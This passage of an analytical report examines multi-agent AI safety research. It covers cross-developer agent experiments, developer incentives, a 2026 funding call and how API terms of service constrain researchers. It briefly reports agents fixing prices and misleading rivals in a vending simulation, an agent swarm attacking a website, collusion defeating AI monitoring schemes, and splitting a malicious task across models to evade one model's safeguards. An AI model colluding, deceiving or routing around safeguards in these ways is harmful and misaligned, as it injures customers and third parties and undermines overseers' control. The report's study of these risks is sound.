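*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) provides the counter-evidence. The researchers, from the universities of Toronto and Chicago, Tsinghua University and the Santa Fe Institute, put three agents in an open-ended conversation with no topic, task or roles, and measured how far its meaning moved from where it started. In their longest runs, of 1,000 rounds, the vocabulary kept growing but the meaning soon stopped moving. They then tried thirteen ways of restoring variety over 200 rounds,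 including combining models from different families. Combining them did not reliably increase variety within a conversation or between separate conversations.

With three conversations per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain. But it does give a reason to expect little from mixing models, because a single model that kept responding to its own output levelled off in much the same way. The narrowing may therefore come from feeding a conversation back into the models rather than from which models take part. Kong and colleagues also found that the companies' models could still be told apart late in a conversation and drifted in partly different directions. For example, DeepSeek-V3's conversations moved towards collectivism and those of Microsoft's Phi-4 towards individualism.

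The two findings are compatible. The groups in the first study had a topic, talked for a few rounds and then wrote something down. The researchers compared the results of many separate groups. The agents in the second study had no topic and talked for much longer. Models from several companies may bring more varied ideas to a short discussion and still not prevent a long one from becoming repetitive.

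### When agents compete

Agents with opposed interests are closer to the case of the hotel and the furniture maker. Researchers often study such agents with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a version with penalties. The penalty is 2 each if both cooperate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector's penalty is 0 and the cooperator's is 10.

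Three fixed strategies show why results from pairing an agent with a copy of itself can be a poor guide to what happens when different agents meet. One agent always cooperates, another always defects, and a third plays tit for tat, which means it cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. Their penalties over ten rounds are as follows.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's penalty | Second agent's penalty |
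|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 20 | 20 |
| Tit for tat | Tit for tat | 20 | 20 |
| Always defects | Always defects | 60 | 60 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | 100 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | Always defects | 64 | 54 |

The unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat player behave identically in every round when each plays copies of itself, so a developer that ran only those tests could not tell which of the two it had trained. They differ against a defector, where the unconditional cooperator loses 100 and the tit-for-tat player loses 64. The defector looks like the worst of the three in tests against copies, but it loses nothing against an unconditional cooperator.

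This example supports testing against other partners, but not necessarily against other companies' models, because in a few minutes a developer can write a script that always defects. However, scripts can cover only the behaviour that their author thought of. The argument for using a rival's model is that nobody knows in advance which strategy it follows, or whether it follows a fixed one.

Tournaments between companies' models suggest that agents do behave differently with partners from another company. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne of King's College London and Alloui-Cros of the University of Oxford had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in populations that also included classic fixed strategies. The researchers varied how likely a game was to end after each round, and collected nearly 32,000 written explanations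 of the models' moves. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in tournaments where this badly hurt their results. Anthropic's models were the most likely to cooperate again after a defection.

If these habits are stable, they partly support the case for outside researchers and partly weaken it. A cooperative model's losses depend on which other agents are in the population, so its developer would not see them by testing the model only against copies of itself. But the developer could measure a stable habit once, against a range of scripted opponents, and then use it to predict many encounters with other companies' models. Cross-developer experiments add most where a model changes its behaviour in response to a particular partner in a way the scripted tests did not reveal.

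Richer simulations give agents more room to behave unexpectedly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which models from different developers each manage a vending machine in the same place and can email and trade with one another. In early 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had organised price-fixing with its competitors and misled them about where to buy stock. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Anthropic's system card for the model similarly reported more manipulation and deception in a multi-agent test where the model had been told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly.

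These episodes show that agents from different companies can form a cartel, which would worry a competition regulator, but mixing companies may not have caused it. If the instruction was the cause, identical agents given the same instruction might well have done the same, and the all-Claude group in Anthropic's pricing game did fix prices. Separating the two explanations would require running the arena many times with the same instruction, sometimes with four copies of one model, repeated for each model, and sometimes with four different models.

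Rankings from large tournaments can hide differences in how agents behave with partners from another company. *Agent Island*, a simulation presented by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, has agents cooperate, quarrel and persuade one another in a game that only one of them can win. Across 999 games among 49 models, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64, far ahead of gpt-5.2 in second place at 3.10. These estimates come from a Plackett–Luce model, which gives each player a single skill level and under which the relative chances of any two players stay the same whoever else is in the game. If gpt-5.5 did unusually well against one company's models and badly against another's, its single score would average the two together. Someone who looked for the difference might still find it in the game records.

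An agent may also respond to what it has been told about its partner. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an introduction to his research on cooperation between AI agents, cites a preprint whose title states that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. If so, agents in a mixed group might cooperate less simply because they know their partners are different. A study that always disclosed the partner's developer would then exaggerate the effect of mixing, while one that never disclosed it might miss an effect that would occur in a market where agents identify themselves.

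### The pairings nobody ran

Outside researchers often have everything they need to run a cross-developer experiment but run a different kind. Han and colleagues, who work at Teesside University, universities in Ho Chi Minh City and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology, had access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. They ran 10,000 games of ten rounds each, and they state that every game was between two copies of the same model.

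The researchers had a good reason to pair each model with its copy. They were studying whether a model's behaviour changes when every penalty is multiplied by the same number, and this pairing kept the partner's identity out of the comparison. Still, 10,000 games spread evenly over the 15 possible pairings would have given each pairing 667, more than twice the 294 needed to detect a mixing effect of 0.1. That design would have provided less detail on the study's own subject, because with ten sizes of penalty and five languages, each pairing would have had only about 13 games in each combination.

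Khatua and colleagues, at Stanford University and SAP Labs, came closer. They designed the coding tasks in *CooperBench* so that two different models could work together. But their main results compare two agents running the same model with one agent doing the work of both. They left other combinations of models to later research, although they had already built the tasks and the messaging tool and had access to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three lower-scoring models.

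These examples count against the claim that outsiders are better placed. Access to every company's models is an advantage only if researchers use it, and both groups could have added a condition mixing models from different companies without a developer's help. Researchers may avoid mixed conditions because same-model studies are easier to interpret and publish, or because there are so many possible pairings.

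### From games to work

A finding from a maze or a prisoner's dilemma is useful to the hotel only if it holds in a different setting. Han and colleagues give a strong reason to doubt that it will. Multiplying all the penalties by ten, or by a hundredth, doesn't change the best move in any situation, so a player who cared only about the penalties would play exactly as before. But the models' cooperation changed substantially with the size of the penalties, and different models often moved in opposite directions, so the average across the five described none of them well.

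Each agent was told that it was either cooperative or selfish, and the effect of this instruction also varied with the size of the penalties. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini instead cooperated more if told they were cooperative. The language of the prompt also changed how strongly the models reacted to the size of the penalties. Some of that difference may come from the wording, because the Chinese and Arabic versions described the outcomes as penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward.

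Suppose a researcher found that an OpenAI model and a Google model cooperate less with each other than with their own copies when penalties range from 0 to 10. With penalties from 0 to 1,000, the gap could grow, vanish or reverse, because each model may react differently to larger numbers. The researcher therefore couldn't use the result to predict how the models would handle a contract for four hundred chairs. A cross-developer result from a game deserves confidence only after it has held up across several payoff sizes and wordings, and most published tournaments report far fewer.

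Some findings from games also hold for work, at least when the partners are copies of one model. Davidson and colleagues found that agents did worse in mazes with a partner than alone, and *CooperBench* reports the same for agents writing real software. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell as agents were added, from 68.6% with two to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

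The opening message also matters in coding tasks. When a coding agent sent a plan in its first turn, the two agents' changes conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% when it did not. Letting the agents talk reduced conflicts for most models but did not significantly raise the share of tasks they completed. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit and still failed, because they never discussed what values their code should use. The mazes could not have revealed this problem, because they only require agents to agree on a route.

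Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find their causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told what its partner was doing but acted as if it didn't know. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and the rest were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. All of these could occur between the hotel's agent and the furniture maker's. A broken promise about delivery would be more serious there, because the agents have different principals and one principal would bear the loss.

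No one yet knows whether any of these failures becomes more common in this kind of work when the partner comes from another company. Testing one pair of companies would cost only about $6,500. The 652 tasks would take 1,304 runs, with each model taking each feature in turn, at roughly $5 a run, the earlier estimate for coding agents with caching.

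## Why might a single developer leave this research undone?

Any leading developer could pay $6,500 to test its coding agent with a competitor's. If developers don't run such tests, it is probably because they expect to gain too little or would have to take researchers off other work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined what three developers had published on safety and what incentives they had to do more. Their survey is now two years old, but they state the premise about weak incentives in enough detail to test it.

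### Eighty papers

The survey covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on technical ways to make large-scale misuse or accidents less likely. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation. Delaney and colleagues read through the three websites and used a program to search an online archive for titles containing certain safety terms. They then assigned each paper to whichever of eleven categories fitted it best.

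Of the 80 papers in the review, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 about mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 10 about robustness to unusual inputs and 9 about tests for dangerous properties. None was mainly about multi-agent safety, which the review defines as understanding and reducing risks from interactions between AI systems.

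The count of zero is not conclusive, because the method misses unpublished work. A company may keep safety research to itself because publishing it would help competitors or attackers, or because nobody wanted to write it up. The search also missed relevant public work. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether agents cooperate, but the title "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues cite four papers from the period that DeepMind staff wrote or contributed to and that the search missed. If all four counted as safety research, the category would have 4 papers out of 84, more than honesty or power-seeking, which have 3 each.

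They also point out that DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation. The companies' leaders were evidently more interested in the subject than one would guess from the count.

Even a higher count would not have shown that companies were studying competitors' models, because the category includes interactions among one company's own agents. The survey also has no matching count for outsiders. Delaney and colleagues mention that academics and civil society had begun to explore the subject, but this doesn't show how far ahead of the companies they were.

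### Blame, regulation and customers

Publications show only part of what a company does, so Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research might improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They left out the values of founders and staff, which may lead a company to do more safety research than its commercial interests would suggest.

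They argue that people can easily trace a single agent's failure to its developer, but that it may not be obvious whom to blame when agents from several companies fail together. Suppose the hotel's agent asks for delivery on 5/4, meaning 5 April, and the furniture maker's agent reads this as 4 May. The chairs arrive after the hotel has opened. OpenAI can say that the other agent should have checked, and Google DeepMind can say that the date was ambiguous.

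When several developers share the blame for damage, each may have too little to gain from paying for research that would prevent it. Suppose a study would cost $200,000 and prevent $600,000 of damage. A developer that would otherwise bear all of the damage gains $400,000 by running the study. If two developers would each bear half, either one still gains $100,000 by running it alone. But if five would share the damage equally, each saves only $120,000, so none of them will pay for the study alone, although together they would be $400,000 better off. Hammond and colleagues expect this collective action problem in multi-agent safety generally. The incentive is weaker still if some of the damage falls on no developer, for example because the hotel just puts up with the delay.

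The argument depends on observers being unable to tell which agent is to blame, and sometimes they can. When Andon Labs reported price-fixing among agents from different companies in its vending-machine simulation, it named Claude Opus 4.6 as the organiser. Anyone with a full transcript can often see which agent proposed what. Blame is much harder to assign when no agent did anything wrong on its own, as with the assistants that each reserved a table at every restaurant in town.

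Divided blame also doesn't explain why a developer would neglect groups made up of its own agents. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, no other developer shared the blame, so OpenAI has good reason to study such swarms. If Delaney and colleagues are right about blame, we would expect developers to study groups of their own agents and leave out their competitors' agents. Anthropic's experiments, in which every agent was a Claude model, fit this prediction, though convenience would explain them just as well.

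The analysis also omits a possible gain in reputation. Delaney and colleagues note that impressive work on interpretability helps a company hire. Good research on groups of agents might also help it hire, regardless of who is blamed when such groups fail.

They also argue that if nobody can say who is responsible for a failure, governments will struggle to write effective rules, and companies will feel less pressure to do research to comply. This seems to me the weakest part of the analysis, because a rule does not have to assign blame after a failure.

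Delaney and colleagues describe laws that require developers to evaluate a model's safety. A regulator could extend that requirement to tests with a fixed set of other companies' agents, but it would have to update the set every few months.

A different legal consideration favours outsiders. Delaney and colleagues, discussing models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them, say that a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it had documented a danger in its product and the danger then caused harm. The same could apply to a developer that discovered its sales agent fixing prices with a competitor's. A university that made the discovery would have less to fear because it would not have sold the agent, although publishing the finding would also inform the developer.

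A developer might still do this research because it is useful. Delaney and colleagues expect that as companies put more agents to work, it will be valuable for those agents to interact and cooperate well. This is convincing for the misread date, because the hotel complains and OpenAI has a commercial reason to make its agent write dates clearly. It is much less convincing when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. If the agents of two furniture makers agree on a minimum price, the hotel pays more, but both furniture makers profit and have no reason to complain.

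Conflict falls between these cases. A customer wants an agent that avoids a breakdown in negotiations but also gets a better deal than the other side. In the earlier invented example, model A took $38 of the $40 available whenever it dealt with model B. A's developer would have a good commercial reason to study that pairing but very little reason to publish the results.

Developers have a safety reason to study collusion, because some plans for keeping AI under control use one model to check another's work and fail if the two collude. But a company that uses its own models for both jobs can study this without using a competitor's models.

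Delaney and colleagues expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant to companies as the companies built more autonomous agents, but thought that barriers such as uncertainty about who is to blame might remain. They concluded that progress could be slow without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or academia. They did not try to establish which of these was best placed to do the work.

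Companies' neglect of a subject is an incomplete argument for outsiders, who would be unlikely to duplicate the companies' work but might still do the research badly. Outsiders may also be well suited to a subject that companies have not neglected. In their survey, Delaney and colleagues suggest that academia might be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the companies' second most published category, because the research does not need the largest models.

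### When researchers are busy

A developer may also leave research undone because its staff have other work. Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes open problems that members of its alignment team considered important. The company says it would like to see progress in many of these directions but lacks the capacity to invest in them itself.

The last item on the list is "learned governance for multi-agent alignment". Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive as many interacting, possibly different systems, which could fail through poor coordination even if each were aligned with human values. It suggests restricting what agents may do in a given context, or rewarding behaviour that benefits the group. Developers might learn such rules by observing the agents, so that the rules adapt when new kinds of failure appear. Anthropic considers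 the subject ready to be studied with both game theory and experiments.

The list is only modest evidence of neglect. Anthropic doesn't say which directions it lacks the capacity to pursue, and it does research in some of the areas listed. It has also published multi-agent experiments since then. But a shortage of capacity bears more directly on comparative advantage than weak incentives do, because time that Anthropic's researchers spent on a competitor's agent would be taken from work on Claude that outsiders may be unable to do.

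Companies can also fill gaps in their research quickly. The 2024 survey had no papers in one other category, controlling untrusted AIs, which means building safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up the subject if outsiders showed that it was promising. By 2025 it was one of the main headings in Anthropic's list of recommendations, which shows that the company was paying attention to it, though not that it had finished any studies. If multi-agent safety follows the same course, companies may take it up within a few years.

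### The 2026 funding call

In June 2026, five organisations offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* describes Schmidt Sciences as a philanthropic funder of unconventional research and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, as a British funding agency. The fifth organisation is Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

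Google DeepMind had also helped to shape the call's subject, as its paper *Distributional AGI Safety* was one of the three that inspired the call. According to Schmidt Sciences, the paper outlines what it would mean for safety if highly capable AI emerged from a coordinated network of specialised systems with access to different tools, data, memory and resources. None of these systems would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI) by itself, meaning roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

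Grants last one or two years. Smaller grants, of up to $300,000, fund exploratory work, and larger ones, of up to $1 million, fund more ambitious or collaborative projects. A $300,000 grant would cover the API bill for the five-model negotiation study 65 times over, so most of the money would presumably go towards salaries and test environments.

For-profit companies can join projects as partners but cannot lead them. The Cooperative AI Foundation explains that only charitable, educational and scientific organisations can receive the money. This is an ordinary restriction on philanthropic grants and does not mean that the funders consider companies bad at the research.

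The funders also judge proposals on what they call philanthropic fit, meaning whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Applicants therefore have to show that companies have little incentive to do the proposed work themselves. A proposal to stop agents misreading each other's dates would probably struggle, because customers already want that fixed, while one to detect price-fixing would have a much easier time.

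The call also invites proposals for tracing failures back to particular agents or interactions. If investigators could reliably establish whose agent caused a failure, each developer would have more to lose from its own agent's conduct, and so more reason to study it. That would weaken one of the reasons for leaving the work to outsiders.

The funders exclude toy systems, including simple repeated games, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to agents with tools and memory in realistic environments. They are therefore asking outsiders for the realism that, according to the main objection, only developers can supply. The agents must have different principals, but their models can all come from one developer.

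### Why would a developer pay outsiders?

Google DeepMind's part in the call might seem to refute the premise about incentives, since a company with no interest in the subject probably wouldn't pay for research on it. But one could also argue that a company that really wanted the research would do it itself.

A developer that pays for outside research can still do plenty of its own. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The fund supports alignment research in general, which OpenAI also does itself.

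OpenAI has said that developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and large-scale computing, while independent teams can pursue ideas that don't fit any single organisation's plans. By that standard, outsiders are well suited to studying short negotiations between released models, because this work needs little computing and no developer is likely to centre its plans on a competitor's agent. They are less suited to studying long tasks with tools or testing unreleased models.

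Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives a similar explanation. The company acknowledges that it has spent the past decade on individual models and that most safety evaluations test models in isolation. It states that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone" and argues that a diverse community of researchers is needed to make safety standards transparent and robust. This is closer to the premise about neutrality than to the one about incentives. A sceptic could reply that calling the problem shared suits a company that sells agents, because it also spreads responsibility when the agents fail.

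The invented study from earlier helps to reconcile the two conclusions. It costs $200,000 and would save each of the five developers $120,000. None would fund all of it, but any one of them could sensibly contribute up to $120,000 if someone else paid the remaining $80,000 or more. A philanthropist who cared about the damage to everyone else would have good reason to do so. The 2026 call is funded in much the same way, with one developer paying alongside philanthropies and a public agency, as one would expect if developers' incentives were weak but not absent. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the named funders, but they could use the published results for free.

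The funders planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026, and as of early October there was no sign of a public list of recipients. The number of projects that connect rival companies' models will be more informative than the total amount awarded, because a developer can study copies of its own model without outside help.

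## What do terms of service let outsiders and rivals do?

Researchers who connect rival companies' models need an account with each company and must accept its terms. Universities and rival developers accept the same standard terms, but a clause that allows a university to run a study may prohibit a rival developer from running it. Whether contracts hinder developers more than outsiders depends on how much the terms restrict rivals in particular.

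The terms change often, so their dates matter. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern its API, took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* on ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. OpenAI issued a services agreement in May 2025, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* lists a successor dated 1 January 2026. OpenAI's consumer terms, also dated 1 January 2026, still forbid using output to develop competing models.

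Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contained a similar ban in April 2025. Google changed the document in June 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), but the summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* also includes the ban. ConductAtlas says that a model wrote its summary of OpenAI's terms and that nobody checked it, so a researcher should use such summaries only as a guide to the contracts.

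The strictest terms came from xAI, the developer of Grok. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 May, forbade customers to benchmark its services at all. xAI now operates as SpaceXSI, whose *Terms of Service* (2026) replaced the May version on 27 October. Anyone planning a study with Grok would need to check whether the new terms keep the ban.

| | Anthropic (June 2025) | OpenAI (May 2025) | Google (April 2025) | xAI (May 2026) |
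|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing products | No building a competing product or service without approval | No using output to develop competing models, with two exceptions | No developing competing models | No helping to develop a similar or competing product |
| Training on output | Banned for competing models | Banned for competing models | Banned for competing models | Banned for any model of the customer's or its providers' |
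| Attacks on the model | No reverse engineering; a separate usage policy applies | No model extraction; no bypassing safety mitigations | No reverse engineering, extracting or replicating | No probing, penetrating or distilling |
| Benchmarking | No ban | No ban | Not among the bans ConductAtlas lists | Banned; performance information is confidential |
| Location | Supported regions only | Supported countries and territories only | Available regions only | No embargoed countries |
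| Customers | Must help to verify their identity and use on request | Must give accurate account information | Professional or business users aged 18 or over | Business users aged 18 or over |

### One clause, two customers

Anthropic's clause restricts the purpose for which a customer uses Claude, so whether a study breaks it can depend on what the researchers' employer does with the results. A university that runs the chair negotiation through Anthropic's API is not building a competitor to Claude, but OpenAI is, and anything it learns about how Claude bargains might help it train its next model.

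Suppose OpenAI's researchers have a GPT agent negotiate with a Claude agent and publish the prices. They have measured something without building anything. If OpenAI then trains its model on the dialogues in which Claude negotiated the better deal, it clearly breaches the clause. It is not obvious whether the clause allows an engineer to read the published results and rewrite the GPT agent's instructions. A developer therefore has more freedom to measure a problem than to fix it, although it usually studies a problem in order to fix it.

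OpenAI's May 2025 agreement banned using output to develop competing models, which is narrower than Anthropic's ban covering competing products and services of any kind. Read literally, OpenAI's clause would let Anthropic test a GPT agent and use the lessons to improve the software around Claude, as long as the output did not go into developing a model. A developer can't avoid such clauses by using a rival's model through a cloud company. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's ban for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud.

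Outside researchers are less likely than rival companies to breach the terms of service, but they still could. Anthropic also forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product. The 2026 funding call allows companies to join projects as partners, and a university that passed Claude's transcripts to a partner that trains models could be in breach. A university that trains and releases its own general-purpose model could also be in breach, because it may count as a competitor.

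The contracts do not completely stop rivals' researchers from working in this field. Davidson and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, published results for models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, although Microsoft may have had separate agreements with some of these companies.

Anthropic has, however, enforced its terms against a rival. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic's spokesman said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of its terms. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools, compared Claude with its own models at coding and creative writing, and checked how Claude responded to prompts on subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Anthropic said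 it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That same month, the two companies published tests of each other's models.

Anthropic distinguishes between testing Claude and using it to build products, so a rival may be able to run the chair negotiation. This weakens the premise about contracts, because developers need permission but aren't prohibited outright. But the same API traffic can serve either purpose, and Anthropic decides how to classify a given use. A university has less need to prove its intentions because it doesn't sell a model.

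### A bargaining game through three APIs

The terms appear to let a university connect agents that run on GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon and have them bargain over chairs. The researchers wouldn't be building a competing model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI assign ownership of the output to the customer. The researchers should use the APIs rather than automate the chat websites, because OpenAI's consumer terms prohibit extracting output with a program.

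Mixing models from different companies can create a problem, because in every dialogue the researchers send Claude's words to OpenAI or Google as input. Prompting a model does not train it, and OpenAI committed in May 2025 not to use business customers' content to develop its services unless they agreed. However, Google may use content from its unpaid services to improve its products and machine learning, according to ConductAtlas. A researcher who used the free version of Gemini to save money might therefore give a competitor Claude's output as training material. Paying for access should avoid this, as should refusing any discount offered in return for sharing data.

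Neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's agreement restricts publishing test results. However, OpenAI required customers to get written permission before using its name on websites, in media or in marketing materials, so a university's publicity office may need to be more careful than its researchers.

The researchers would face different restrictions if they added Grok under xAI's terms of May 2026. xAI barred customers from using any tools to benchmark its services, and the scaffold that runs the negotiation is arguably such a tool. Customers owned the output, but xAI treated information about the services' performance as its own confidential information. On a literal reading, the researchers could publish a transcript in which Grok overpaid for the chairs but not a table showing how often it did so.

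Davidson et al. and Han et al. have both published results for xAI's models, which suggests the company tolerates ordinary academic comparisons. But xAI could close any account at any time at its sole discretion, so researchers who relied on that tolerance had no protection.

A study that mixes models from several companies has to satisfy every provider's terms, which becomes harder with each company added. If each of five developers independently allowed 80% of proposed designs, all five would allow only about a third of them. (The 80% is invented, and in practice the companies' rules overlap.) Dropping one developer's model would also cut the number of cross-company pairings from ten to six.

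Access also depends on location. A collaborator in a country that one developer doesn't support can help analyse the transcripts but cannot run that developer's agent. Only outsiders in countries that every developer supports can use all the companies' models.

### An agent trained on transcripts

Because developers retire their models and long experiments with them are expensive, a researcher might want a permanent, cheaper substitute. They could make one by collecting transcripts of closed models negotiating and training an open-weight model to imitate them. The terms of service are much more restrictive about this kind of training.

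xAI's May terms ruled it out: customers could not train their own models on output, whether or not those models competed with Grok. The other three companies forbid it only if the new model competes with theirs, and none of the quoted clauses defines how similar a model has to be. A small agent that only haggles over furniture and never leaves the university seems unlikely to qualify. One that bargains well in general, and that the university releases for anyone to download, is closer to a product these companies sell. Anthropic at least provides for approval, so the sensible course is to ask.

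OpenAI's agreement contained two exceptions. A customer could use output to customise OpenAI's own models through its paid services. A customer could also train models mainly intended to classify or organise data, provided it did not distribute them or make them commercially available to third parties. Under the second exception, a university could train a detector to flag price-fixing in negotiation transcripts. But it could not share the detector with other researchers, so they could not easily check it or use it on their own data.

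Mixed transcripts are even harder to use because they contain two companies' output. If Claude plays the buyer and Grok the seller, a researcher who deletes Grok's lines to comply with xAI's terms is left with half a conversation. Claude's lines will also repeat and answer Grok's offers, so in practice the strictest contract applies to the whole dataset.

Recording only open-weight models avoids the API contracts, but the models' licences can contain similar restrictions. xAI's 2025 licence, for example, permits research but does not allow using output to train other general-purpose models.

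Even researchers who don't train models face a version of this problem if they publish their transcripts, because anyone can train on a public dataset, including companies that never signed the contracts. A university that posts thousands of Claude dialogues is probably not supporting a third party's attempt to train a competitor if its purpose is to let others check the work, but Anthropic's terms leave this unclear. Releasing the data under a licence that forbids such training would show good faith. Giving access only to people who ask for it would be safer still, but fewer readers would check the work.

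### A test meant to provoke harm

Researchers who study collusion have to give agents an opportunity to collude. For example, they might give two furniture sellers' agents a private channel, tell them to maximise profit and see whether they fix prices. This tempts the agents without disabling any safeguard. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement and Anthropic's terms do not obviously forbid such a study, though it must also comply with both companies' separate usage policies. xAI's ban on probing its services might well have covered it.

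Different rules apply if the agents refuse and the researchers try to trick them into going ahead. OpenAI forbade customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibited jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, without prior authorisation. A university that wants to study how easily one company's agent can jailbreak another's therefore needs permission from the company whose agent is under attack, and probably from the attacking agent's developer too.

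Mixed groups also raise a question that neither contract clearly covers. An adversary who divides a malicious task between Claude and a weaker model, as in the experiment by Jones and co-workers, can avoid sending Claude any request it would refuse. The adversary can then do the harm that Claude's safeguards are meant to prevent, without jailbreaking Claude. Whether this counts as bypassing a safety mitigation depends on whether the term refers to the filter on a single request or to the harm the filter exists to prevent, so a cautious researcher would ask in advance.

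Researchers' legal risk also depends on where they run the agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf and require them to provide suitable oversight. These terms prevail over the main agreement where they conflict. If an agent in a price-fixing study emails a real furniture maker, the researchers are responsible for that email. They can avoid most of this risk by keeping the agents in a closed environment with invented firms, but this makes the test less realistic.

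The most likely penalty is suspension. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice, and accepts no liability for lost data or other losses. OpenAI could suspend an account for a breach, a legal requirement or a security emergency, without notice where necessary. Losing one account halfway through a study's runs may ruin the comparison.

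The financial risk is usually smaller, but not negligible. Anthropic and OpenAI generally limit a customer's liability to what it paid them over the previous twelve months. The earlier five-model negotiation study cost about $4,600, so the limit would average about $917 per developer. But the limit does not apply to the customer's duty to cover certain claims from third parties, such as a firm harmed by a use that broke the rules. OpenAI's limit also does not apply to wilful misconduct, which its lawyers might argue includes deliberate jailbreaking. xAI's limit did not apply to breaches of its general restrictions, which included the ban on benchmarking. A university's lawyers may refuse to approve a study because of these exceptions, even though no developer has threatened to sue.

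### Why the terms are strict

Developers have good reasons for some of these clauses. A researcher testing whether an agent will help with fraud may send the same prompts as a fraudster, and the company can't see the intention behind them. A rule that let anyone bypass safeguards for research would therefore mainly help people willing to lie about being researchers.

The other main reason is copying through distillation, in which a company sends a strong model many prompts and trains its own model on the replies. This can transfer much of the strong model's skill for far less than the original training cost. Anthropic has argued that customers who train competing models on Claude's output are using its infrastructure and investment against it. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through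 about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

This helps to explain why Anthropic may ask customers to verify their identity and use, and why an honest study might attract suspicion. In the five-model design with 294 runs per pairing, each developer receives about 35,000 calls. A program generates all of them, and most are variations on a few hundred scenarios. The accounts in Anthropic's accusation averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so to the company, a university's negotiation study might look more like distillation than many of those accounts did. Researchers can reduce the risk by telling each developer about the study beforehand, but then the developer knows that a test is coming.

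A ban on benchmarking is much harder to defend. Publishing how often Grok reaches an agreement doesn't give anyone a copy of Grok or help anyone commit fraud. The company might want the ban to avoid embarrassment, but that is little reason for anyone else to accept it.

Developers can't easily see what customers do with output once they have it, so they enforce these rules mostly by controlling access. The best-known cases involving people who test models concern testers outside universities. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could produce images very close to film stills. In 2024 OpenAI warned users who tried to extract the hidden reasoning of its o1 model that they could lose access to it. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who ran a programme at Mozilla that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems. A few cases are not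 enough to show how often researchers lose their accounts, and they leave out studies that researchers decided not to attempt.

### Protection for researchers

In March 2024, after reviewing the policies of seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that rules against misuse, and their enforcement, also discouraged honest safety research. Some researchers feared they would lose their accounts or be sued if they tested a model or published the results. Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for such research.

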